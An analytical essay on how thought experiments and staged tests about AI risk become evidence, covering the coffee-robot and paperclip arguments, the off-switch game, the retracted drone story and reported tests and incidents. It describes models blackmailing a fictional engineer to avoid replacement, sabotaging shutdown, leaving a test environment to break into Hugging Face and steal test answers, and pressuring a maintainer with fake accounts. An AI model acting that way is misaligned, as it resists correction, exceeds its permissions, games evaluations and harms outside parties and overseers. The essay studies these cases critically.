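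Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the argument itself. She told the magazine that a person who goes to get a cup of coffee does not start accumulating resources or making sure that nobody can interfere, so there is no reason to assume that intelligent machines would. She is objecting to the assumption that an intelligent agent pursues one goal and ignores everything else. Apollo's test is not evidence against her objection, because the prompt told the model to be single-minded. The test does show how at least one model behaved when given that instruction, and ordinary users could write something similar without thinking about the consequences.

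Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque foundation Ikerbasque, objected on more philosophical grounds, telling the magazine that a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a body that it must constantly maintain, and that it would then put its own existence before any task. If Di Paolo is right, people should not say that today's chatbots want to live. But the coffee robot does not need to care about living. It disables its off switch so that it can get the coffee, and it would be just as hard to turn off as a robot that wanted to survive.

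### The blackmail test

The system card for Claude 4 also describes the best-known staged test of 2025. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as "an assistant at a fictional company", as Quartz quotes the card, and gave it emails suggesting that the company would soon take it offline and replace it. Other emails revealed that the engineer responsible for the decision was having an extramarital affair. According to Fortune (2025), the testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The company, the engineer and the affair were fictional, so no real person was threatened.

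The most widely repeated figure was 84 percent, the share of runs in which Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. It is easy to misread as a forecast of how the model will treat its users. According to Fortune, the testers had built the scenario to leave the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. The high rate shows that the model would readily choose blackmail under those conditions, but it gives almost no information about how often a model at work in a real office would face such a choice, or would look for a better alternative.

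Anthropic added the caveat that Opus 4 "generally prefers advancing its self-preservation via ethical means", and the model tried milder approaches before it turned to threats, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). The blogger John Gruber (2025) quotes a part of the card in which Anthropic reports little evidence of "systematic, coherent deception" and no sign of hidden goals. But Quartz quotes Anthropic's admission that every version it tested "can be made to act inappropriately" to preserve itself. Axios also reports that an outside group advised against releasing an early version, which had schemed more than any other leading model the group had encountered.

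Headline writers had little room for these details. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reads as if a real crime took place, although the article refers to simulated threats. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* includes the 84 percent figure in its full headline, but the future tense makes a test result sound like a prediction. The Axios headline was the most accurate of the three because "shows ability to" describes only a capability, which a staged test can establish.

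Hinton retold the blackmail test too, at the AI for Good summit in July 2025. When an interviewer asked which behaviour of current models was most worrying, Hinton mentioned a model "deciding to blackmail the engineer" who planned to switch it off, but did not say that the engineer was fictional. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), below a summary that makes both the model and the engineer plural, with AI systems attempting to blackmail "engineers". Someone who read only the summary could reasonably think that this had happened repeatedly to Anthropic's staff.

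Hinton added that nobody had trained the model to blackmail people, and that it had picked up the idea from text on the internet. Quanta Magazine explains GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker similarly, noting that the internet is full of complaints about CAPTCHAs from people with poor eyesight. Hinton finds this origin alarming because nobody planned the behaviour, whereas the magazine presents it as reassuring because a program that produces plausible text was bound to produce something of the kind.

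### Advertising and role-play

Quanta Magazine speculates that companies may publish these stories as publicity, since system cards are voluntary and a frightening story about a product may be "the best advertising money can't buy". That motive would explain why OpenAI left out the researcher's hint, but so would a lack of space. Both companies also published findings that make their models seem less dangerous, such as GPT-4's failure to copy itself. Most of the selection seems to happen later, when speakers and journalists repeat the lie or the blackmail and omit the rest of the system card.

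The essay is right that listeners need to know about the prompts, and that Harari and Hinton should have mentioned them. But it doesn't follow that the stories are "just stories" or "marketing copy", as the essay calls them, because GPT-4 did write the excuse and Opus 4 did write the threats. Mitchell, the magazine's main expert, said that if people give such systems access to their bank accounts, the results could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

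Role-play matters for predicting how a model will behave outside a test. A model that threatens a fictional engineer because the scenario reads like a thriller may behave differently in an ordinary office. Finding out requires varying the test scenario or observing models in real settings.

### Trying out the off switch and the paperclips

OpenAI had the argument behind the coffee robot thought experiment in mind when it invited ARC to test GPT-4. A footnote in the system card explains that a system that does not preserve itself for long enough will fail to achieve its goal, even when the goal does not include survival. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code and delegate to copies of itself. It then tested whether GPT-4 could make money, set up more copies of itself and become harder to stop, and found that it could not. The test used early versions of GPT-4, which is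 now very old, without any extra training for the task, so the result does not show what current systems can do.

Palisade's shutdown test is the closest of these tests to Russell's coffee robot, with maths problems in place of the coffee and a shutdown warning in place of the off switch. One important difference is that some of OpenAI's models could sabotage the shutdown even when instructed to allow it. Russell's robot was built only to pursue coffee, so it has no reason to leave the switch alone, whereas a model that disables a shutdown it was told to accept is also disobeying its users. The thought experiment alone does not predict this disobedience. One possible explanation is that training rewarded the models so heavily for finishing problems that the instruction carried less weight, which would also make the test a case of specification gaming.

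The argument is supposed to apply to any sufficiently capable machine with a goal, but Clark reported sabotage by only some models from one of the four companies Palisade tested. That is a reason to think training matters and developers can affect the outcome.

Nobody could stage the whole paperclip story, because it needs a machine that can defeat all of humanity, but researchers can test parts of it, such as whether a model stops when it has made enough of something or whether it gathers resources that nobody offered. ARC's work on GPT-4 covered the second question. Even a clear positive result would not show that a model that takes too much in a test could go on to take over the planet.

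### When a test reaches a real target

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for researchers, disclosed a break-in involving "tens of thousands of automated actions". Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and another model that OpenAI called "even more capable". The models had left OpenAI's controlled test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that they were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

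OpenAI ran the test, but Hugging Face was a real company that had no part in it, so this was an incident. The evidence is also far better than for the drone story, which came from one speaker who withdrew it. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts. The theory that companies invent such stories as advertising does not explain why Hugging Face, the victim, published first.

In the first weeks, people could be sure that the break-in had happened and still disagree about why, because much remained unclear. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented incident" and promised a technical report, while its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study,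 according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Commentators disagreed, mostly about how important the break-in was. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as the first publicly known attack that an AI system had designed and carried out by itself, and complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what that implied. Nathan Hamiel (2026), who works at a security firm, wrote in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* that everyone in the field was losing their minds and needed to put things in perspective. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expected more incidents of the same type. Marcus is a well-known critic of inflated claims about AI, so people can accept that this event happened without being inclined to believe alarming stories about AI.

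Someone who had read only the Quanta Magazine essay from three months earlier would have been badly prepared for the summer's events. Its narrower conclusion, that there is no reason to fear AIs developing a will to live, still holds, because the models at Hugging Face were seeking test answers and nobody has reported that they were trying to avoid shutdown. But its suggestion that the stories are only stories has not held up, and Mitchell's warning about systems with access to the real world now looks much more accurate.

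A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute also reached a real target that month. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute says that no harm resulted, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

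The institute then replayed the scenario and tested the role-play explanation directly. If the model had attacked only because it took the target for a prop, it should have attacked less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. It did not, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This counts against role-play as a complete explanation but does not rule it out, because a model can read that a person is real without treating the statement as true, especially if its training included many made-up scenarios. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also described the scenario as a test more often, so this improvement may not carry over to a setting they treat as real.

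### A small paperclip maximizer?

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer*, called the break-in "an actual instance" of the paperclip thought experiment. In his version, somebody asks an AI for as many paperclips as possible, and it builds a robot army to harvest all the iron on the planet, including the iron in human blood. Neither the army nor the blood is in Bostrom's 2003 paper. Miessler's main point is that the AI does what it was asked, but in the process does things its owner neither wanted nor expected.

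The Hugging Face break-in fits that description. OpenAI wanted its models to do well on the test and presumably took for granted that they would not attack another company to do so. Some people had played down the break-in, saying the models were only following instructions. Miessler replies that the instruction explains the goal, but the problem lies in the steps the models took to reach it, where limits that were obvious to the humans had no effect. This is a good reply, and it applies equally to Apollo's renewable energy test.

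The two cases also differ in other ways. The test had an end, so a model with all the answers would have had nothing left to gain, whereas the paperclip maximizer can always gain by making more paperclips. The models did not take over anything on a scale that people could not reverse, and Miessler calls the event "pretty benign" in a note at the end. They also did not do quite what OpenAI had asked, because the test was supposed to measure ability and a high score from stolen answers does not. In that respect the break-in resembles the case of the boat that circled a lagoon for points, although the boat stayed within its game.

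The comparison also depends on whose paperclip maximizer is meant. Miessler writes that an AI which came up with its own goal "would be a separate problem". Yudkowsky says he meant the paperclips as an example of that problem, so he could not accept the break-in as an instance of it. The break-in is a much better match for Bostrom's factory AI, whose owners gave it the wrong goal.

How closely the incident matches a thought experiment depends partly on the prompt, as it does in the staged tests. Miessler reports that OpenAI had told the models to solve the test "at any cost", but also paraphrases the instruction as "Try your best, basically." A break-in would be far more surprising after the second instruction than after the first. Anyone retelling the event should therefore quote the instructions, if OpenAI has published them, as well as describe what the models did.

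## What an invented case can prove

Unlike the Hugging Face break-in, the paperclip maximizer is invented, so it is not evidence of what AI models do, however similar the two may be. People sometimes keep using a case as evidence even after learning that it was made up. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023), a commentary on the website War on the Rocks, quotes critics of autonomous weapons who said, after the Air Force drone story was retracted, that it "nevertheless shows the urgent need for international law".

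A rough calculation with made-up figures shows how much weaker the story became as evidence once it turned out to be invented. Suppose someone sees a 10 percent chance that drones of this kind are very unsafe and would attack their operators in half of all simulated tests, and a 90 percent chance that they would do so in only one test in a hundred. A report of one real test that ended in an attack should raise the 10 percent to about 85 percent, because an attack is 50 times as likely if the drones are very unsafe. A made-up test should leave it at 10 percent, because a speaker can make up the same story whether or not the drones are very unsafe. Even the real report deserves less weight if there were many tests and only the alarming one was presented at a conference.

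The story's reasoning can still be good or bad after the retraction.

### Arguments in story form

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002) that thought experiments are ordinary arguments told as vivid stories. Thinking alone cannot supply new facts about nature, so whatever a thought experiment teaches about the world must be reasoned from what the thinker already knew, whether stated or not. It can therefore go wrong in the same two ways as any argument, through a false premise or a step that doesn't follow.

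Vivid details do not show that an invented case could happen. Norton imagines an electric motor that turns a generator, which feeds its current back to the motor, while a shiny brass meter shows that there is power to spare. The scene is easy to picture, but it breaks the law of conservation of energy.

Thought experiments can also contradict each other. In one, engineers double the radius of a helicopter's rotor and halve its speed, and the lift stays the same. Repeating this forever gives an infinitely large rotor that does not turn but still holds the helicopter up. In another, the rotor starts at rest and produces no lift, and doubling its size any number of times doesn't change that. Norton expects any theory of thought experiments to explain what went wrong in cases like this. The mistake here is to assume that endlessly doubling the moving rotor ends in something physically possible.

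Other philosophers think thought experiments do more. James Brown believes the right ones let people grasp laws of nature directly, much as they see objects. Norton replies that people can tell when their eyesight is unreliable, as in weak light, but can't tell when this other kind of perception fails. Tamar Gendler argues that thought experiments can reorganise a person's concepts in a way that argument alone cannot. Norton answers that arguments do this too. Gendler's view partly fits the coffee robot example, which helps people distinguish a reason to avoid shutdown from a wish to live.

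Who is right matters little for AI stories, because even Brown's theory is about laws of nature, and knowing a law would not tell anyone how many drones have attacked their operators.

### Could happen, would happen, happens often

People use invented cases to support three claims: that something could happen, that it follows from a certain design, and that it happens often.

An invented case can most easily support the claim that something could happen. According to Cooper (2005), in *Thought Experiments*, a person who runs a thought experiment answers a series of "what if" questions, and if the answers fit together into a consistent model, the scenario is possible. This method is only as reliable as the person's knowledge. Someone who had never heard of the conservation of energy might wrongly find Norton's motor consistent. A real example is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone's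 imagination. OpenAI's boat race established that a program can score well without finishing the course.

A claim about a design is a conditional claim that a machine built in a certain way would do a certain thing in certain surroundings. An invented case can prove such a claim as firmly as a mathematical proof if its premises are complete, but it does not show whether anyone builds such machines.

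A thought experiment can't show how often something happens, because that requires counting real cases. If it includes a real statistic, the statistic supports the claim about frequency and the story adds no further evidence. The statement "AI systems resist being switched off" sounds like the result of a count, even when the speaker's only source is the coffee robot thought experiment.

### The coffee robot in numbers

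Stuart Russell's coffee robot supports a claim about a design, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, failing is worth 0, and there is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. The robot can disable the switch first, but the time and effort would lower the value of either outcome by *c*.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, it gets the coffee nine times out of ten, so its expected value (the average over many attempts) is 0.9. If it disables the switch, it always gets the coffee but incurs a penalty of *c*, so its expected value is 1 − *c*. Disabling the switch has the higher expected value when *c* is below 0.1.

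The arithmetic is trivial, and anyone who doubts the conclusion has to look at the premises:

- The robot picks whichever action has the highest expected value, and only the coffee and the cost count.
- A robot that someone has switched off does not deliver coffee.
- The robot knows about the switch and how likely people are to use it.
- It is able to disable the switch for less than 0.1.
- The coffee is worth 1 whether or not anybody reaches for the switch.

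Russell's point was that the list includes no desire to survive. But the result depends on the numbers. If people press the switch only once in a thousand trips, disabling it is worthwhile only if the penalty for doing so is less than 0.001, and even looking for the switch might carry a larger penalty.

Designers could also add a penalty of 0.5 for touching the switch. The robot would then leave it alone, but it would still gain from any other way of keeping people away that reduced its reward by less than 0.1, such as locking a door. The drone story has the same structure, because the trainers penalise the attack on the operator but not the one on the communication tower.

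### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops the premise that the robot knows what the coffee is worth. Russell, a co-author, used the coffee line to introduce the paper's theorem.

The game has a robot and a person. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action has a value *U* to the person, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but does not know *U*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats *U* as a random draw by Nature that only the person can see.

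Suppose the coffee robot assigns a 0.9 probability to its owner benefiting from the coffee and a 0.1 probability to the coffee doing her equal harm, perhaps because her doctor has forbidden it. The owner knows which is true and acts on that knowledge.

| Value of the coffee to the owner | Probability | Result if the robot bypasses her | Result if it waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1, because she lets it go |
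| −1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0, because she switches it off |
| Expected value | | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The robot now does better by leaving the switch alone, even if disabling it carries no penalty. The chance of being switched off is 0.1 in both calculations. In the first, every switch-off prevents a coffee worth having, but here the owner presses the switch only when the coffee would hurt her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a person who always chooses correctly. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

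Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }.

The first expression is the good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by going ahead without asking. In the example they are 0.9 and 0.1, so Δ is 0.1. The gain is above zero whenever the robot thinks both good and harm are possible. It falls to zero when the robot is certain which will result, and if the robot then expects its owner to make even occasional mistakes, it does better to bypass her.

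If the owner in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever choice is right, waiting is worth 0.9 − *e*, so the robot should wait only if she is wrong less than a tenth of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch".

They also studied a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². For this robot,

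Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(*C*).

Here π′ is how much more readily the person lets the robot proceed as the action gets better, and P(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting for her decision helps when the robot is unsure and she responds sensibly to what is good for her. Making the robot as unsure as possible would make it safe to switch off but not very useful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the game is limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

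The claim that "any sufficiently capable robot with a goal will resist being switched off" is too broad, because a capable robot that is unsure of its goal may not resist. The off-switch game does not refute the narrower claim about a robot that is certain of its goal. The game is also an invented case, so it does not show that anyone has built a robot that defers to people because it is unsure of its goal.

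### Hamilton's defence, premise by premise

After Colonel Hamilton withdrew the drone story, he said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome", as Full Fact quotes him. "Plausible" is a stronger claim than "possible" but a weaker one than "common". For the outcome to be plausible in a drone that is in service, at least four things have to be true:

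- The drone earns points for destroying missile sites and does not lose enough points for harming its operator.
- It can still fire when the operator is dead.
- It can represent the operator as the reason it is missing out on points, and can attack that person.
- Nobody discovers the problem in testing.

The premise about points has the most support. Designers often leave something important out of a reward, and DeepMind's researchers collected dozens of such cases. Leaving out the operator's life would be an unusually bad oversight, but forgetting the tower is easier to believe. Some developers might even encourage workarounds. Wood describes a proposal from two authors at the US Army War College to put a robot in a situation it is badly equipped for and let it explore new ways of fighting. Wood writes that a drone that got round its operator would be a failure, but also a step towards that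 kind of initiative.

Whether the drone could fire without its operator depends on how the approval system works, and the published story does not explain it.

The drone would also need some way to represent the operator. A program that receives only radar signals and learns by trial and error might never connect a missed strike with a person in a control room. A system built around a language model may already have learned from its training data that drones have operators and that operators use communication towers. Hamilton's premise is therefore much more believable for some designs than for others, but the society described the drone only as "AI-enabled" in its summary.

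Wood's main disagreement with people who found the story alarming is about testing. In Wood's view, a drone that fired on its operator would show why weapons are tested, since finding such behaviour is one of the main reasons for doing it. The drone would fail the review that the Pentagon requires under its Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and would need more work before anyone could deploy it. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* quotes Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, on another safeguard. He says aircraft designers always include a second computer, programmed in the old-fashioned way, which can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange.

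This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one bad test would condemn the whole technology. It is less reassuring about faults that tests miss, such as Wood's own main example. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line, taking down navigation, fuel systems and some communications. The planes got home and engineers soon fixed the fault, but the pilots had discovered it in flight. A test can catch only what it includes, so a simulated mission without an operator could not show whether the drone might attack one.

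Hamilton was therefore right about a narrow claim. No experiment is needed to see that a drone with these rewards, knowledge and powers would have a reason to attack its operator. But his thought experiment cannot show whether an Air Force drone would have all of them, and still have them after testing, because that depends on real engineering.

Wood also goes too far in writing that events like those in the story are "real and important elements" of weapons testing. That is a claim about actual events, and the F-22 fault, though real, was a software crash, not a machine attacking its controllers.

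In *The Military AI That Went Rogue (Only It Didn't)*, a WIRED newsletter, Knight (2023) asked whether science-fiction speculation of this kind is itself a safety risk. Wood gives a reason to think so. If every reported fault leads to calls to abandon a project, developers will learn to hide faults.

### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who may have invented the paperclip maximizer, has also warned people against learning about AI from stories. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he describes saying "Suppose we build a very smart AI" and hearing in reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" The people who ask this know the film is fiction, but they treat it as a historical case, as if the war had happened on another planet.

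Yudkowsky's main complaint is that stories have no probabilities. A forecaster can give a 30 percent chance to one possibility and 20 percent to another, but a novelist has to choose one and do the same for every other detail. The choices also have to be entertaining. A film in which humanity suddenly dies out would be dull, so screenwriters prefer a long war in which people can beat the robots.

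Yudkowsky admits making a similar mistake. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had the most advanced technology but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was treating fictional events as evidence.

The coffee robot is invented too, but its conclusion follows from premises that anyone can inspect. The incidental details don't affect the calculation, which stays the same if the coffee becomes tea or the robot becomes a delivery van. In *The Terminator*, by contrast, the war happens because the screenwriters wanted one. If changing a detail does change the conclusion, as with the drone's ability to fire without approval, that detail is a premise, and the storyteller ought to defend it.

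Part of the warning still applies to thought experiments. Yudkowsky argues that most of the work in forecasting is finding which possibilities deserve attention, and people who start from a memorable story skip that work. An audience that spends an hour on whether a drone would kill its operator may never discuss a more common objection to such weapons, that they may not be able to tell a missile site from a civilian building.

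Yudkowsky describes a related error as arguing from imaginary evidence. In his example, someone claims that anybody who reached the end of a rainbow would find gold there, then treats the imagined gold as proof. The critics who said that the drone story "nevertheless shows" the need for a law came close to this error. They could have argued that a law should guard against a merely possible outcome, but they would have needed reasons other than the drone story.

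### An agent with only one goal

Melanie Mitchell objects that a person who goes to fetch coffee doesn't hoard resources or guard against interruption. Her objection is to the premise that only the coffee counts. People care about many other things, so for them tasering the customers in a coffee shop would carry a penalty far larger than 0.1. The calculation gives the right answer for them once *c* includes that penalty. Mitchell has shown how heavily the conclusion depends on a premise that many listeners never notice, but she has not refuted the calculation.

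Mitchell made another comparison in Quanta Magazine, with OpenAI's video generator Sora. Nobody worries that Sora will try to avoid being shut off before it finishes a video, and she thinks people fear chatbots more because chatbots use language. That may well explain the fear, but the argument also assumes that the machine can disable its off switch. A video generator that cannot act on its surroundings can't do that, whereas an AI agent with access to a computer might be able to.

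Mitchell also likes an article by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who says big corporations really do pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences. Mitchell thinks this explains where the fantasy comes from. But if Chiang is right, people have already built something that roughly fits the premise. How well AI models fit it has to be tested, and the results so far differ from model to model.

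### Risks that nobody should test

Defenders of thought experiments can reply that for some risks there is no alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* notes that people use some thought experiments because the scenario could not be run in reality. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) goes further, arguing that the idea that AI might wipe out humanity is "one that we should not test empirically" unless people are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which would increase the risk if there is one.

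Kovarik and colleagues take no side on whether the risk is real. They ask what a theoretical model would need to contain to help settle the question, and they explain their method with the example of a rocket. Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still be useful for checking Bob's argument, but it has to include the Moon's motion.

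Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. A useful model must let the AI take apart almost anything around it and must include an outcome that represents extinction. Its basic actions cannot simply be labelled "help" and "harm". It must also give the AI at least one way to escape its restrictions, such as copying itself or interfering with safeguards that are part of the same world. Each requirement makes the model harder to solve, and the researchers suspect that a model that met all of them might be too complicated for current methods.

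The paperclip maximizer falls well short of this standard because Bostrom's few sentences do not describe the world in enough detail. It can still serve as an illustration, but the fact that it cannot be tested does not make its premises more likely to be true.

The Air Force could have run Hamilton's drone experiment in simulation without hurting anyone, and the result would have been evidence. The risk of harm therefore doesn't excuse relying on an invented story in this case.

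## How invented cases are marked in AI writing, databases and other fields

Colonel Hamilton had no test to report, so he needed only to tell the audience that the drone was imaginary. Writers on AI risk mark invented cases in several ways, from a single word before an example to a separate section of a paper. Databases of AI failures have rules that exclude most invented cases. Outside AI, a Canadian medical journal admitted in 2026 that it had described made-up patients for 25 years without telling its readers, and its attempt to add the missing labels caused a new problem.

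### Words in front of the story

The shortest label is a single word, such as "Scenario:". In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) argue that nobody can reliably control weapons that choose their own targets. They illustrate each type of failure with a short story that starts with this label. In one, a system has to reduce the enemy's presence, which it judges by the sound of gunfire. It starts attacking anything loud, including construction sites and celebratory fireworks.

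Anyone who copies this story from the beginning will copy the label too. The stories also have no footnotes, unlike the general explanations above them, and a careful reader may notice this. But after the label, Colijn and Podar write in the present tense, and their later sentences could come from a news report. One story leads to "widespread destruction, humanitarian crises, and international condemnation". "Scenario" is also ambiguous in military writing, where it can mean the setting of a real exercise, so a reader might think that somebody had run a simulation that included the fireworks.

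The label covers the stories but not the claims they illustrate. In the main text, Colijn and Podar write that autonomous weapons "may actively resist shutdown commands under specific conditions". In the summary table near the start, this becomes "AI resists shutdown, overriding human control", without the "may" or the conditions. These qualifications are gone before anyone retells the claim, and a summary table is the sort of thing people put on slides.

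Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* for a wide audience and included made-up stories to help readers picture the risks. One is headed "Story: Bioterrorism" and is described in its first sentence as "an illustrative hypothetical story". In it, a biotechnology company releases an AI model to approved researchers, the model leaks, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus that kills millions of people.

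The heading alone would be a poor label, because journalists also call their reports stories. The sentence below it makes clear that the case is invented, but three paragraphs follow without a reminder, so someone who quoted only the last paragraph would omit the label.

The same chapter contains true stories that are just as vivid. It opens with five men boarding Tokyo subway trains on the morning of 20 March 1995 to carry out an attack by the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people. A few pages later, it describes a real 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines so that it looked for poisons instead, and within six hours it proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. A month later, a reader could easily combine the real terrorists, the real weapon-designing AI and the invented virus into a single event.

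The details give some clues to which stories are true. The true ones include dates and the name of the cult, whereas the invented one has no date and leaves the biotechnology company and the extremists unnamed. Hendrycks and colleagues kept it vague to avoid giving anyone ideas. The vagueness makes the story look less like news, but it also leaves a suspicious reader with nothing to check.

Another option is to give speculation its own section. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a critique of research papers, recommends this, according to the summary in Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020). The example is a paper on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network. The paper compares dropout with sexual reproduction only in a section called "Motivation". Someone who reads the whole paper will know how seriously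 to take the comparison. But people usually cite a paper rather than a section, so this label would do little to stop the errors that Greenberg traced through the literature on muscle disease.

Reports on staged tests need to label the setting as invented without implying that the model's behaviour was invented too. When Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at "a fictional company", readers had to work out that the company and its engineer were fictional but the model's threats were not. Jose and Stastny's heading for their machine-written magazine article, "synthetic document", marks the article as written by a model but doesn't show which of its claims are false.

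### Lists of things that happened

People who collect real cases need to show that nobody made them up. Victoria Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples gives a source for each one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, went further by including first-hand accounts from the people who had run the experiments. Researchers who evolve computer programs and simulated creatures had long told each other about surprising results, but mostly by word of mouth.

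These people can misremember too, but a reader at least knows whom to ask. The tank story never had such a witness.

### What the databases let in

For one early set of cases in the AI Incident Database, the collectors read the first three pages of results from a series of Google searches. They left out results that were "hypothetical, academic and/or did not cause real harm". This rule excluded both thought experiments and real failures that had hurt nobody, without distinguishing between them.

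By 2022 the database had a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criteria but still showed where AI might do harm. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed putting these in a second category, an arrangement similar to that of aviation and computer security databases. An "incident" would be a case of harm or near harm, and an "issue" a risk of harm.

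*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part, and an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Editors should normally reject "thought experiments, forecasts, and speculative scenarios without an event". It is less clear whether an invented case could still be accepted as an issue, because the list of exclusions also includes demonstrations of possible attacks on AI systems, yet the guide elsewhere classifies a paper about a theoretical attack as an issue.

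The database has no known entry for the Air Force drone story. Under the current rules, editors should reject it as an incident whether or not it is true. The Royal Aeronautical Society first published it as an Air Force test in which only a simulated operator died, and the guide excludes model errors that "remain inside testing". The corrected version describes a thought experiment. The story would clearly qualify only in a retelling like TweakTown's headline, in which a military official died.

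This means nobody can use the database to find out whether such a story is true. If there is no entry, nobody may have run the test, or somebody may have run it without anyone being hurt. An entry would not prove the story true either, because the database records public allegations and its editors do not investigate all of them.

When the facts are in doubt, editors add "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly" to the title. These words suit a disputed event but not a thought experiment, because "A drone reportedly killed its operator" still suggests that there is an event to dispute. Tom's Hardware and The Irish Times used "reportedly" in their headlines about the drone. That was reasonable at the time, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that the case was invented.

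Atherton and McGregor also say that editors should revise a record if later reporting undermines its central claim, and may have to reclassify or remove it. However, editors must attach copies of the original articles to each record and keep the published headlines and wording, which could help to preserve the false version. This is the right policy for an archive, because the copies would be useless as evidence if editors changed them. But a copy of Vice's article from the evening of 1 June 2023 would still have the killer drone in its headline, and readers would need the rest of the record to learn that the story was false.

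Older entries are a poor guide to what editors would accept today. For example, the database lists OpenAI's boat race, which the current rules would probably exclude because it harmed nobody.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar service. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". A thought experiment is not an event, so it should not count as a hazard. A real simulation in which a drone attacked its operator probably would, even though the AI Incident Database would not accept it as an incident. The OECD's monitor is not known to have an entry for the drone story either.

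The OECD has an entry for a real Air Force drone test, *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026). According to the entry, a YFQ-44A drone found and targeted "a digital threat" and then launched a missile under human supervision. The drone and the missile were real, but the target was apparently simulated. The entry includes a note that the test caused no actual harm.

The summary of the test ends with "[AI generated]", which means that a machine wrote the summary, though a hurried reader might think it refers to the test. A machine-written summary of the drone headlines of 1 June 2023 could have the same accurate label and still be false. Responsibility for such a mistake would also be unclear, because a disclaimer warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as the official views of the OECD or its members.

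### A medical journal's invented patients

Since 2000, the Canadian journal *Paediatrics & Child Health* has published short teaching columns, most of which begin with a patient's case, followed by statistics and clinical advice. The journal has corrected 138 of these columns to explain that the cases are fictional, according to Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published*. The journal made the corrections after The New Yorker revealed in January 2026 that a co-author of one column had admitted making up the case.

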